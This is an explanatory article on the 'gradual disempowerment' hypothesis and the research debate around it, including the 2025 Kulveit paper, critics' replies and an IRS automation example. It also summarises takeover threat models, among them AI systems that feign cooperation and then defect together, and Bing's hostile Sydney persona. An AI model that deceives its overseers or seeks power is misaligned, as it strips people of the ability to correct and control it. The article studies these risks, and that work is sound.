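# Research groups working on gradual disempowerment since 2025

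## What gradual disempowerment means and where the idea came from

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems gradually take over the work and decisions that people now handle. The loss would happen without an AI seizing power or any single event marking it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that the outcome could be as bad as the sudden catastrophes that most AI risk researchers had worked on, and could plausibly end in human extinction.

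### A tax office, one step at a time

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is an example of the early steps. Machine-learning models already pick out anomalies in tax returns, and the agency compares those returns with other data to find likely fraud. Employees then organize the correspondence with the taxpayer and read the replies, which is the slow part. The agency is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps of a task on its own, for this stage, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. Jim Clifford, the official responsible for the integrity of returns, wants the agent to review the taxpayer's reply, summarize it, build the case and hand it to an employee when a decision is needed. He said that "making judgments" will stay with people.

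It is hard to object to any of this. The federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, by an official estimate that FedScoop cites, and the IRS is short of staff. It cut 31,000 jobs, 28% of its workforce, in 2025, according to Brookings in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*. Taxpayers had 25 million sessions with the agency's chatbots and voice bots in that year's filing season, according to The Washington Times (2026). Heckman (2026) wrote in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that by October 2026 the agency's chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS", and that headcount was mostly unchanged despite more than 4,000 new hires.

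The administration cut these IRS jobs first, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss, so AI did not push these employees out. Congress's auditors later found that IRS units had also cut staff who supported the AI work, FedScoop reported. The example shows how software moves into work that people used to do, but it is weak evidence that competition from better machines drives people out, which is the cause Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

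Suppose the employee who receives the finished case agrees with its recommendation nearly every time, so her manager lets small cases close without her and raises the limit a year later. Then the agency asks the same system to propose which groups to audit, since it has processed every file and no employee has. Each step saves money and may well reduce errors, and the agency could take them all without anyone wanting the eventual result. But a taxpayer with odd circumstances can no longer reach anyone who can use discretion, and the official who might have noticed a cruel rule, and objected or delayed enforcing it, no longer has that job. A government that wants to collect an unjust tax can do so without the cooperation of thousands of clerks. If taxes on the profits of AI come to supply most of its revenue, it also no longer depends on most citizens' earnings, and Kulveit and colleagues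 expect that a state in this position would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

### Alignment without anyone aligning

Kulveit and colleagues examine the state, the economy and culture as societal systems, meaning large structures that shape people's lives and that people's actions shape in turn. AI researchers normally use the word "alignment" for the degree to which an AI system does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to societal systems, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that existing systems are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument requires only that economies and states serve people to some degree today, and that something keeps them doing so.

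Societal systems serve people partly because of explicit control, meaning deliberate steering: people vote, go on strike, boycott companies and choose employers whose work they approve of. Kulveit and colleagues think the larger part is implicit alignment, the tendency of these systems to serve people because they cannot function without people's work, cooperation or attention. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, maintain the long chain of production behind it, and the consumer can pay for it mainly because she also does work that others will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the share that pays for labor has stayed near 60% for over a century. Because people supply most of the work and most of the demand, the economy produces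 roughly what they want without anyone having set that as its goal. Kulveit and colleagues remark that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Explicit control depends on implicit alignment more than it may seem. A strike works because the employer has no other workers, and a boycott works because households have money to withhold. If human labor were no longer needed, both would remain legal but lose most of their force.

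How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. In the relative case, people's share of influence falls, but they may still prosper. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which GDP grows fast and people live comfortably on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of decisions and control a growing share of resources. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure their own basic interests. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that human survival requires because people would have so little left to spend. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the relative case as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. A reader who cares about welfare but not much about control may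 find the relative case tolerable, and the definition does not resolve that disagreement.

The hypothesis describes a form of what researchers call structural risk, which arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one actor's error or malice. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists "gradual loss of control" separately from "sudden loss of control". He ties structural risk to feedback loops and cascading effects in complex systems, which can fail even when every component works as intended. He notes that an investigator cannot trace harm to a single agent when it comes from the interaction of many parties. In the tax office, the fraud team, the manager and the software supplier could each justify what they did.

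### Takeover, coup and unemployment

Most work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, has concerned deliberate misuse or sudden takeover. In a takeover, an AI system with its own goals, perhaps after a period of deception, abruptly carries out a plan to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, and there is a last moment at which people could still stop it. Kulveit and colleagues assume neither a jump in capabilities nor coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. They conclude that methods for making each AI system follow its designers' intentions, which are the main technical defense against takeover, would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

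A coup by a few people who use AI is also planned, and the planners gain power. A president, for example, could use an automated army, which would have no soldiers who might refuse an order. Earlier debate often focused on the danger that AI may concentrate power in a small group of humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept that danger, but they ask readers to consider that much of the power may also pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general. A chief executive who insists on slow human oversight loses ground to a competitor who drops it, so even the people at the top have to delegate to keep their positions. In practice the two dangers overlap. Would-be autocrats would find it easier to seize a state that no longer needed clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing policy.

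Job loss is even more closely related to gradual disempowerment, because it is part of how disempowerment would happen. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, and displaced workers moved into other jobs. The worry is that AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work, leaving displaced workers no other jobs to move into. A generous basic income could keep them out of poverty without preventing disempowerment, because they would have no labor to withhold if the payments shrank. A recession that puts millions out of work does not disempower them in this sense, provided that employers will need them again.

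### Two forerunners

Several parts of this idea are older than the name. In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) set out to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators, and noted that none of his concerns was new even then. His first scenario starts with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people actually hold. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap because large-scale trial and error works only where success is measurable. In this scenario, companies end up profiting by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People patch the measures for a while, until this becomes too complex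 for human reasoning and they have to automate it as well.

Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper". Human control over the levers of power slowly becomes less effective, though people do get richer for a while, and there may be no single point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. In a second scenario, "going out with a bang", AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well while it serves their aims, then all stop cooperating at the same time during some crisis. Christiano presented both scenarios as consequences of researchers failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

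The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a more formal distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the decisive hypothesis, abrupt large-scale events destroy humanity or its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have been compounding for years. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few of the promised new jobs have appeared. Scholars of AI ethics already studied the harms she lists, and she partly aims to show that they and existential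 risk researchers have more in common than either group supposed.

Christiano had already described a slow decline driven by competitive pressure, with no clear moment of alarm, and Kasirzadeh had described interacting systems and the feedback between them. Kulveit and colleagues mainly added a cause. In their account, institutions gradually stop serving people because they no longer depend on them. This can happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks, a case that Christiano's scenarios leave out. Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, their account also requires no trigger or collapse. An economy could perform better than ever by the usual statistics while serving people less and less. They organized their argument into six claims and called for research on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment and how to protect human influence.

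Some critics see less difference between the two later papers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, puts the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in one class of gradual scenarios, and faults that class for including feedback that makes matters worse while omitting feedback that would slow the process down. He objects that strikes, protest movements and open political conflict hardly appear, although they are common in the history of technology. The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organize. They answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to shape policy and public opinion against any such effort. But they deduce this from incentives, and Jedlička is right that their answer draws little on how people have resisted new technologies in the past.

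### Six authors, seven affiliations

Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025 and revised it the next day. A condensed, eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. A position paper argues for a view and need not report experiments, so its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the argument worth the field's attention, not that anyone had tested it.

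Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas contributed equally as lead authors. Kulveit belongs to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and Douglas to Telic Research. Nora Ammann worked at both ACS and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds research. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. David Krueger was at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto. None of these organizations builds leading AI models, and no single laboratory produced the paper. A laboratory that publishes a new account of a danger can quickly assign its own staff to the problem, but these six people were spread across seven organizations, most of which existed for other purposes.

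The institutions closest to the danger mostly look at one system, or one type of failure, at a time. The IRS listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025. When the Treasury's inspectors examined five high-impact ones, they found no documented impact assessment for two of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The agency has agreed to complete the missing documentation. But each assessment covers the purpose, data and effects of a single use, so even 225 perfect assessments could miss how the uses together affect the taxpayer's position. AI companies' tests of dangerous capabilities, as Chin describes them, typically cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, but not gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If the danger comes from thousands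 of defensible decisions in offices that do not answer to one another, it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

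## The 2025 paper's argument, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims, of which the first five are premises and the last is the conclusion. Some are empirical claims about how the world works now, some are forecasts, and the conclusion also contains a value judgment. In paraphrase:

1. Economies, governments and other societal systems broadly produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will. *(Empirical.)*
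2. Explicit control, such as voting, and implicit alignment, through reliance on human labor and cognition, keep them doing so. *(Empirical, about causes.)*
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will be less able to influence them by either route, and the outcomes might drift away from what people want. *(Forecast.)*
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. *(Forecast.)*
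5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others. *(Empirical about the links, a forecast about their effect.)*
6. If misalignment grows in several systems together, people will likely end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. *(Forecast, then value judgment.)*

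The argument depends on a forecast that societal systems will come to rely less on people, but the six claims don't include it. Claim 3 only covers what follows if that happens. Kulveit and colleagues make the forecast separately, expecting machines to become more competitive than people in almost all societal functions, including decision-making, art and companionship. A reader who thinks AI will stall well short of that can accept all six claims without worrying about disempowerment.

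The wording is also cautious. Claims 3 to 5 use "might", "may" or "can", and "likely" appears only in claim 6, where it is conditional on misalignment having already grown. Read strictly, the argument shows how the catastrophe could happen but includes no estimate of its probability.

### The economy

Markets have no built-in morality, and Kulveit and colleagues mention human trafficking as an industry that human demand sustains. Claim 1 is still easiest to defend for the economy, where people supply most of the work and demand.

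AI could replace people both as workers and as decision-makers. It can do their work, which reduces what they earn and can spend. It can also make choices, such as which applicant a company hires, which supplier it uses and which product a shopper sees first.

Companies would adopt AI mainly because their competitors do, and AI has an advantage even where it performs no better than a person. A company can copy a trained model for the price of the computing power, whereas a hospital that needs a second radiologist has to find someone else who trained for a decade. Employers of people also pay minimum wages and social security contributions, and AI carries few equivalent costs. Another incentive, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", takes effect before the technology is ready. A student who expects software to translate contracts by the time she graduates will not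 spend five years learning to do it, and no agency will pay to train her. The resulting shortage of translators makes the software necessary.

"Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates the effect on pay with a simple model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages first rise, then collapse before automation is complete. Perhaps this is because machines at first make everything else plentiful, so the remaining human tasks are scarce and well paid, until too many people compete for too few of them. If the model is right, a decade of rising wages would not count against the hypothesis, which makes it harder to test.

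None of the six claims covers ownership, the obvious way to keep influence without working. A retired couple who live off an index fund do no work, yet companies still compete to sell them what they want. If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits of automation and can spend them as they like. Labor's share of income could then fall to zero while human demand still directed production.

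Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues answer that property rights depend on institutions that may themselves change. Governments determine what people can own, which contracts courts will enforce and who may take part in which kinds of exchange, and they have seized property before. The couple's fund is worth something only as long as courts and tax authorities honor their claim to it. In 2018, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered the possibility that competition from AI would make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to preserve their property rights.

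Owners could lose influence even if nobody confiscates their assets. They might keep their shares but have to leave every decision to AI to stay competitive. Their wealth might also grow more slowly than the economy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's assets grow by 5% a year and the economy by 10%, the family's share of the total halves in about fifteen years. But the aristocrats lost out to other people, and humanity as a whole could lose its share this way only if assets passed to owners who are not human. Kulveit and colleagues raise that possibility in one sentence, about some AI systems that "effectively own themselves", and do not explain how the law would come to permit it.

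It is more likely that a few people will own nearly everything. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores an outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom is also possible. If ownership became that concentrated, property rights could hold perfectly and still protect hardly anyone, since most people would own so little.

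The reply about institutions shows that property is not a separate safeguard, because it is only as secure as the state that enforces it. This doesn't mean property rights will fail. Governments have reasons to honor them even if they don't need workers: investors who fear confiscation move their money, and a legislature that can cancel a pension fund's shares can also cancel a billionaire's. Even so, few people who study the question sound confident. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written by the organizers of a 2025 meeting, describes the best available plan as still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

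### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and they borrow an evolutionary view in which ideas and customs compete to spread among people. A recipe or a good way of settling quarrels spreads because it helps those who adopt it, while other ideas spread more like parasites, by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion. Both kinds need living people to carry them. A creed that told its followers to stop eating would die out with them, and one that made them poor and weak would tend to die out as other communities outcompeted theirs. This limits how harmful a culture can become. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, since it did not rule out ideologies that led to genocide.

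Earlier inventions such as the printing press copied and carried ideas, but people still had to write, choose and read them. AI can do all three. An idea could then spread because it is easy for machines to process or pass on, even if it helps no one.

One early case is Sydney, a persona that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023, becoming moody, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as a cultural strain that survives partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading, the harms were small, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep the persona from emerging. The episode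 shows that machines can help a cultural strain survive, and that people can notice and suppress it.

The incentive to adopt AI here is partly personal. A chatbot will listen patiently every night, which few people have a friend to do. AI can also tailor a song or story to one person at almost no cost. Once much of social life runs through such systems, people who avoid them miss out, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the law. Societies have slowly developed what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies" to spam, online radicalization and addictive feeds, but they worry that AI may produce new versions of these faster than people learn to handle them.

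A culture can flourish and still be disempowered. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now have better tools for making traditional art and closer ties between tribes than before, but their cultures are marginal within the states they live in. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

Claim 1 is hardest to apply to culture, because culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. People in many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. If an AI-made culture led people to want exactly what it supplied, it would satisfy their preferences perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it is still possible to analyze how different cultures affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it replaces preferences with welfare as the standard. Deciding what welfare consists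 of requires a value judgment, so applying Claim 1 to culture does too, even though the claim looks empirical.

Psychological evidence does not clearly support either outcome. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which Nozawa and colleagues (2026) placed non-speaking robots in family homes. Within days, children had bonded with the robots, which gave them a sense of safety when apart from their mothers. He also cites reactance theory, which predicts that people will try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking from them. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and others to resist them. If so, the culture would be divided, and opponents of AI would still have some influence over it.

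### The state

Scholars have long studied how states depend on their people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive because they relied on their citizens for labor, taxes and military service. Even an autocracy has to educate its people if it competes through skilled work. According to the paper, investment in education and the rule of law under authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

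AI could take over the work of clerks, such as those in the tax office, and of soldiers and police. These people now limit a government's power because they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it harms the communities they come from, and because individual officers can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both limits, and a government that can predict unrest can stop it before it starts. AI might also draft and interpret laws. Citizens could then need an AI system to learn what the law requires of them, and legislators could need one to learn what they are voting for.

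Governments have strong incentives to make these changes. They fear falling behind rival states, they want to save money, and software that works as intended does not take bribes or build its own power base. Citizens could also benefit from less crime and better public services. They would still vote, but the government would have fewer reasons to care about the result.

The best evidence for claim 3 concerns rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or other outside sources than from taxes. Their governments tend to be more independent of their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since, so institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Rentier states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show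 what happens when a government needs neither.

A state can also fail its citizens by becoming too weak. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) draws on an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates society and one that cannot govern it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Surveillance could lead to despotism, or the state could lose its legitimacy to private actors with their own AGI. A weak government might need its citizens badly and still be unable to protect them, so a state that depends on its people does not always serve them.

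### Competition between states

Claim 3 is that a government might neglect people it no longer needs. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, makes the stronger argument that competition can force a government to neglect them. He presented it in July 2025 as joint work with Allan Dafoe, and Schaeffer (2025) recorded the steps in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, institutions that compete well therefore replace those that don't, whatever they do for people. A new technology that seems harmless can then make people worse off if it gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

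In Tilly's account of the past, the same mechanism benefited people. Rulers who educated their subjects and gave them political rights gained better workers and more willing soldiers, so competition favored treating people well. But if machines do the work and the fighting, schools are only an expense, and a rival that closes its schools can buy more machines. MacInnes and colleagues write in *Anarchy as architect* (2024) that, more generally, under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

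Schaeffer wrote that he could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. This is partly because each step of the argument is close to a truism, and the dispute is about how strong the selection is. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. Selection between states now works mainly through imitation and relative decline, which are slower and leave governments some room to keep policies that weaken them.

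Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, spoke next and directly rebutted MacInnes. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread when successful ones reproduce or are imitated. An equilibrium is a situation in which switching to another strategy brings no advantage. Patell argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* gives this result in one sentence and does not describe the model behind it.

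A textbook repeated game shows how such a result can arise, though Patell's own model may work differently. Suppose that each year two rival states either protect their citizens' welfare or sacrifice it for strength. If both protect it, each scores 3. If both sacrifice it, neither gains on the other and each scores 1. If only one sacrifices it, that state gains an advantage and scores 5, but its rival responds by sacrificing welfare in every later year, and from then on both score 1.

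Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to next year's score compared with this year's. Protecting welfare forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking ranks is worth 5 now and 1 in each later year, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Protection is the better choice when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

So a state that cares about next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to defect. In evolutionary terms, defecting would do worse over time and would not spread.

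This good result is fragile in three ways. The same game has another equilibrium, in which both states sacrifice welfare from the start, and the mathematics does not determine which one they will reach. The result also depends on the rival being able to respond. If a year's lead in AI were enough to win outright, the first state to sacrifice welfare would have no retaliation to fear. Finally, adding states makes it more likely that at least one will sacrifice welfare. Suppose each state independently has a 5% chance per decade of getting a government that does so. The chance that no state gets such a government in a decade is about 90% with two states, but only about 36% with twenty.

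The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* also presents Patell's result as holding only under certain conditions, such as competition between two states. MacInnes claims only that technology can erode welfare when competition is strong enough. Both can be right, in which case they disagree only about which conditions resemble the real world, which has nearly two hundred states but perhaps only two that lead in AI. Even if Patell's conditions hold, his equilibrium removes only the pressure from foreign rivals, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could still neglect them for domestic reasons.

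### From profit to law and back

In claim 5, three separate problems become one. Suppose a health insurer saves a great deal of money by automating its claims department, and a legislator then proposes that a person must review every refused claim. The insurer can spend its savings on lobbyists, campaign donations, advertisements about lower premiums, and research on the mistakes that tired human reviewers make. Many voters follow the debate on social media, and Kulveit and colleagues note that companies with heavy investments in frontier AI own most of the largest sites.

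Public opinion shifts, and the bill passes with an exemption for approved software. Insurers that kept their human reviewers now have higher costs than their competitors, so they automate too. Fewer employees pay income tax or union dues, and the treasury relies more on the insurers' profits. When someone proposes a similar bill the following year, it has fewer supporters and they have less money, though nobody has broken the law or planned this outcome.

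Using one system to repair another can also backfire. A basic income funded by taxes on AI profits would leave households dependent on a government that no longer needs their earnings. If the government regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power over the government further exposes it to whatever shapes their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another.

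The links in this loop are real. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. But medical research and lawsuits later turned opinion against smoking, and many governments then raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors. If the links between systems are "agnostic" to human values, as Kulveit and colleagues say, they can spread a correction as well as a problem. Claim 6 therefore depends on the harmful influence winning, which they expect because the incentives to adopt AI apply in all three systems at once.

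Jedlička supports his complaint about missing resistance with examples. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI, and activists have held hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data. He adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organizing than earlier protesters were. He admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also imagines a bloc of workers and companies who depend on AI for their income and defend its expansion, which would speed up disempowerment.

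He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge. Divergence would help only if the more cautious countries could compete with the others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that they could not, and that the most powerful economies would belong to the states whose people have the least influence. This is the question MacInnes and Patell disagree about.

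The last step, at which the loss becomes irreversible, needs its own mechanism. Jedlička does not rule it out, but he thinks a sudden revolt could interrupt the gradual scenario even after years. Kulveit and colleagues answer mainly that governments with AI-equipped security forces could prevent such a revolt. Their claim that the loss would be permanent therefore depends heavily on a forecast about policing and war, which they support in far less detail than their account of why companies automate. Jedlička also argues that people may act on the expectation of powerful AI before it arrives, and so prevent the future they feared.

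### Cowen and the question of collusion

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded in February 2025 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Gradual Empowerment?*. He called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but said he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners, because people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply.

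Cowen's main argument is that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against her, with or without AI. Yet societies rarely exploit people this way, because their members do not collude enough. He saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude enough either, especially across borders, and thought "checks and balances forever" was far more likely.

The question about control does little to weaken claim 2, which does not require anyone to steer the economy as a whole. The point about collusion mostly addresses a different argument, since Kulveit and colleagues blame competition among many separate companies and states, not coordination among AI systems.

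Cowen's example is still useful for asking what protects a lone individual now. Employers compete to hire her and shops compete to sell to her, so anyone who treats her badly loses her to someone else. This protects her because she has labor or money to offer. If she had neither, a thousand competing companies would protect her no better than one. Cowen's case therefore depends on his assumption of widespread human ownership, and on the property rights needed to sustain it.

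It also matters what competition among AI systems would favor. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge asked how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. He published the transcript under his first name as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026). Checks and balances between AI systems could prevent any one of them from dominating and still leave no one looking after people.

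### The premise that matters most

The argument depends most on claim 3, that societal systems might drift away from what people want once they rely on people less. The first two claims lead up to it, and the fifth explains how the drift would spread. The property objection and Cowen's response both amount to the claim that something other than human labor would keep the systems serving people.

The weak form of claim 3, that people lose bargaining power when others no longer need their work, is well supported. The conclusion requires a much stronger form, that property, law, elections, custom and the goodwill of those in charge would together be too weak to replace others' dependence on people's work. This stronger form is the least supported part of the argument. Many countries give rights and care to children and to people with severe disabilities, who cannot strike and pay little tax,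 but this does not settle whether the stronger form is true, because these people have relatives who work and vote. Rentier states do not settle it either, because their armies are still human. There is a separate dispute about whether AI systems that faithfully represent each person could make up for the lost dependence.

Claim 6 relies on the same untested idea. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst systems of the past needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. They infer that a system that didn't need people would not face this limit. No historical case can confirm that, because no society has ever been able to function without human work. A country that automated its army, its administration and most of its tax base, and still answered to its citizens a generation later, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But if the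 hypothesis is right, the citizens of that country would find out only after losing much of their power to reverse the automation.

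## Whether aligned AI would remove the problem

If everyone had a highly capable, honest AI adviser that worked only for them, people might keep their influence even after employers stopped needing their work. Gradual disempowerment would then result mostly from AI systems failing to serve their users, which alignment teams at AI companies and elsewhere are already working on. Separate research groups would have little to add. But if loyal advisers would not be enough, the problem would remain even if those teams succeeded completely.

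### The case for loyal advisers

The objection has three steps. First, people would know they were losing influence, because their AI advisers would tell them. Second, they would want to keep it. Third, they could act together, because their advisers could negotiate with one another far faster than people can. Disempowerment could happen only if at least one of these steps failed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the best-known version of this argument in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). Greenblatt wrote that loyal and competitive AI representatives would resolve most of these concerns if people got them early enough. The phrase "intelligence curse" comes from *Intelligence Curse*, which predicts that powerful actors will have reasons to break the social contract once capital and control over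 AI matter far more than people do. That work concerns economic and political incentives and mostly leaves out culture.

In Greenblatt's account, a representative could invest a person's savings as skillfully as a large fund invests its own money. It could also warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that their government would soon stop answering to them. To make these representatives available, he would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Many providers could then compete to sell versions loyal to the user, with safeguards against uses such as making bioweapons.

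He also gave low priority to research on how whole societies work and how to align them, because it seems hard and he thinks aligned AI advisers could do it when people need it. If he is right, groups that study the question now are working slowly on something AI will later do well. But he spent only about an hour and a half on the post and called its proposals quick guesses.

Greenblatt had also raised more basic doubts in a comment on a list of research projects by Raymond Douglas. He asked why it would help to make human workers briefly more productive if full automation was coming anyway. He said he could not hold in his head a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims, but added, "I might just be missing some aspect of the situation." This is milder than calling the thesis incoherent, but it is a bad sign for the paper's clarity if an experienced researcher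 cannot tell which step is supposed to fail. Douglas answered that the period in which people working with AI outperform AI alone is a crucial window for useful work, and so worth extending. He thought the remaining disagreement came from deeper assumptions that a comment thread could not settle.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, develops the objection by questioning why the people in control of AI would compete so hard that they lost their own power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If researchers had solved alignment, those people could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their rivalry was heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible, as in the game between two states.

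The notes conclude that convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. They describe coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved, but rate these about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. That figure is a guess, not backed by a model. The notes also argue for waiting, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond with better tools, while a takeover may not.

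This is a good argument against the claim that *all* people would lose influence, but it offers much less reassurance to everyone outside the few dozen. Most citizens would be about as powerless under a small group of owners and officials as under machines, and the notes accept that economic and political pressures could bring this about without anyone plotting it.

### Loyal to whom?

Kulveit (2025) replied to Greenblatt in June 2025 with *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He pointed out that people are not the only actors in the world. As an illustration, he supposed that individuals have 60% of the capacity to pursue goals, corporations 20% and states 20%. If every individual gets an AI representative, corporations and states will presumably get them too, and they can pay for much more computing power.

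Large organizations already hire better lawyers than most people can afford. But a company that defends a lawsuit today relies on human thinking, so a clever claimant can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit expects a cheap AI model to lose to an expensive one far more reliably. Companies also have to divide their thinking among many employees, who forget things, misunderstand instructions and pursue their own careers. AI could remove much of this handicap, which individuals never had. If so, organizations would gain more from AI than people would, even if both had equally good models.

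If the tax office's software were perfectly aligned with the agency, the taxpayer would still have lost the clerk who could use discretion. Better alignment might even make the taxpayer's position worse, because perfectly obedient software would never quietly disobey the agency to help her.

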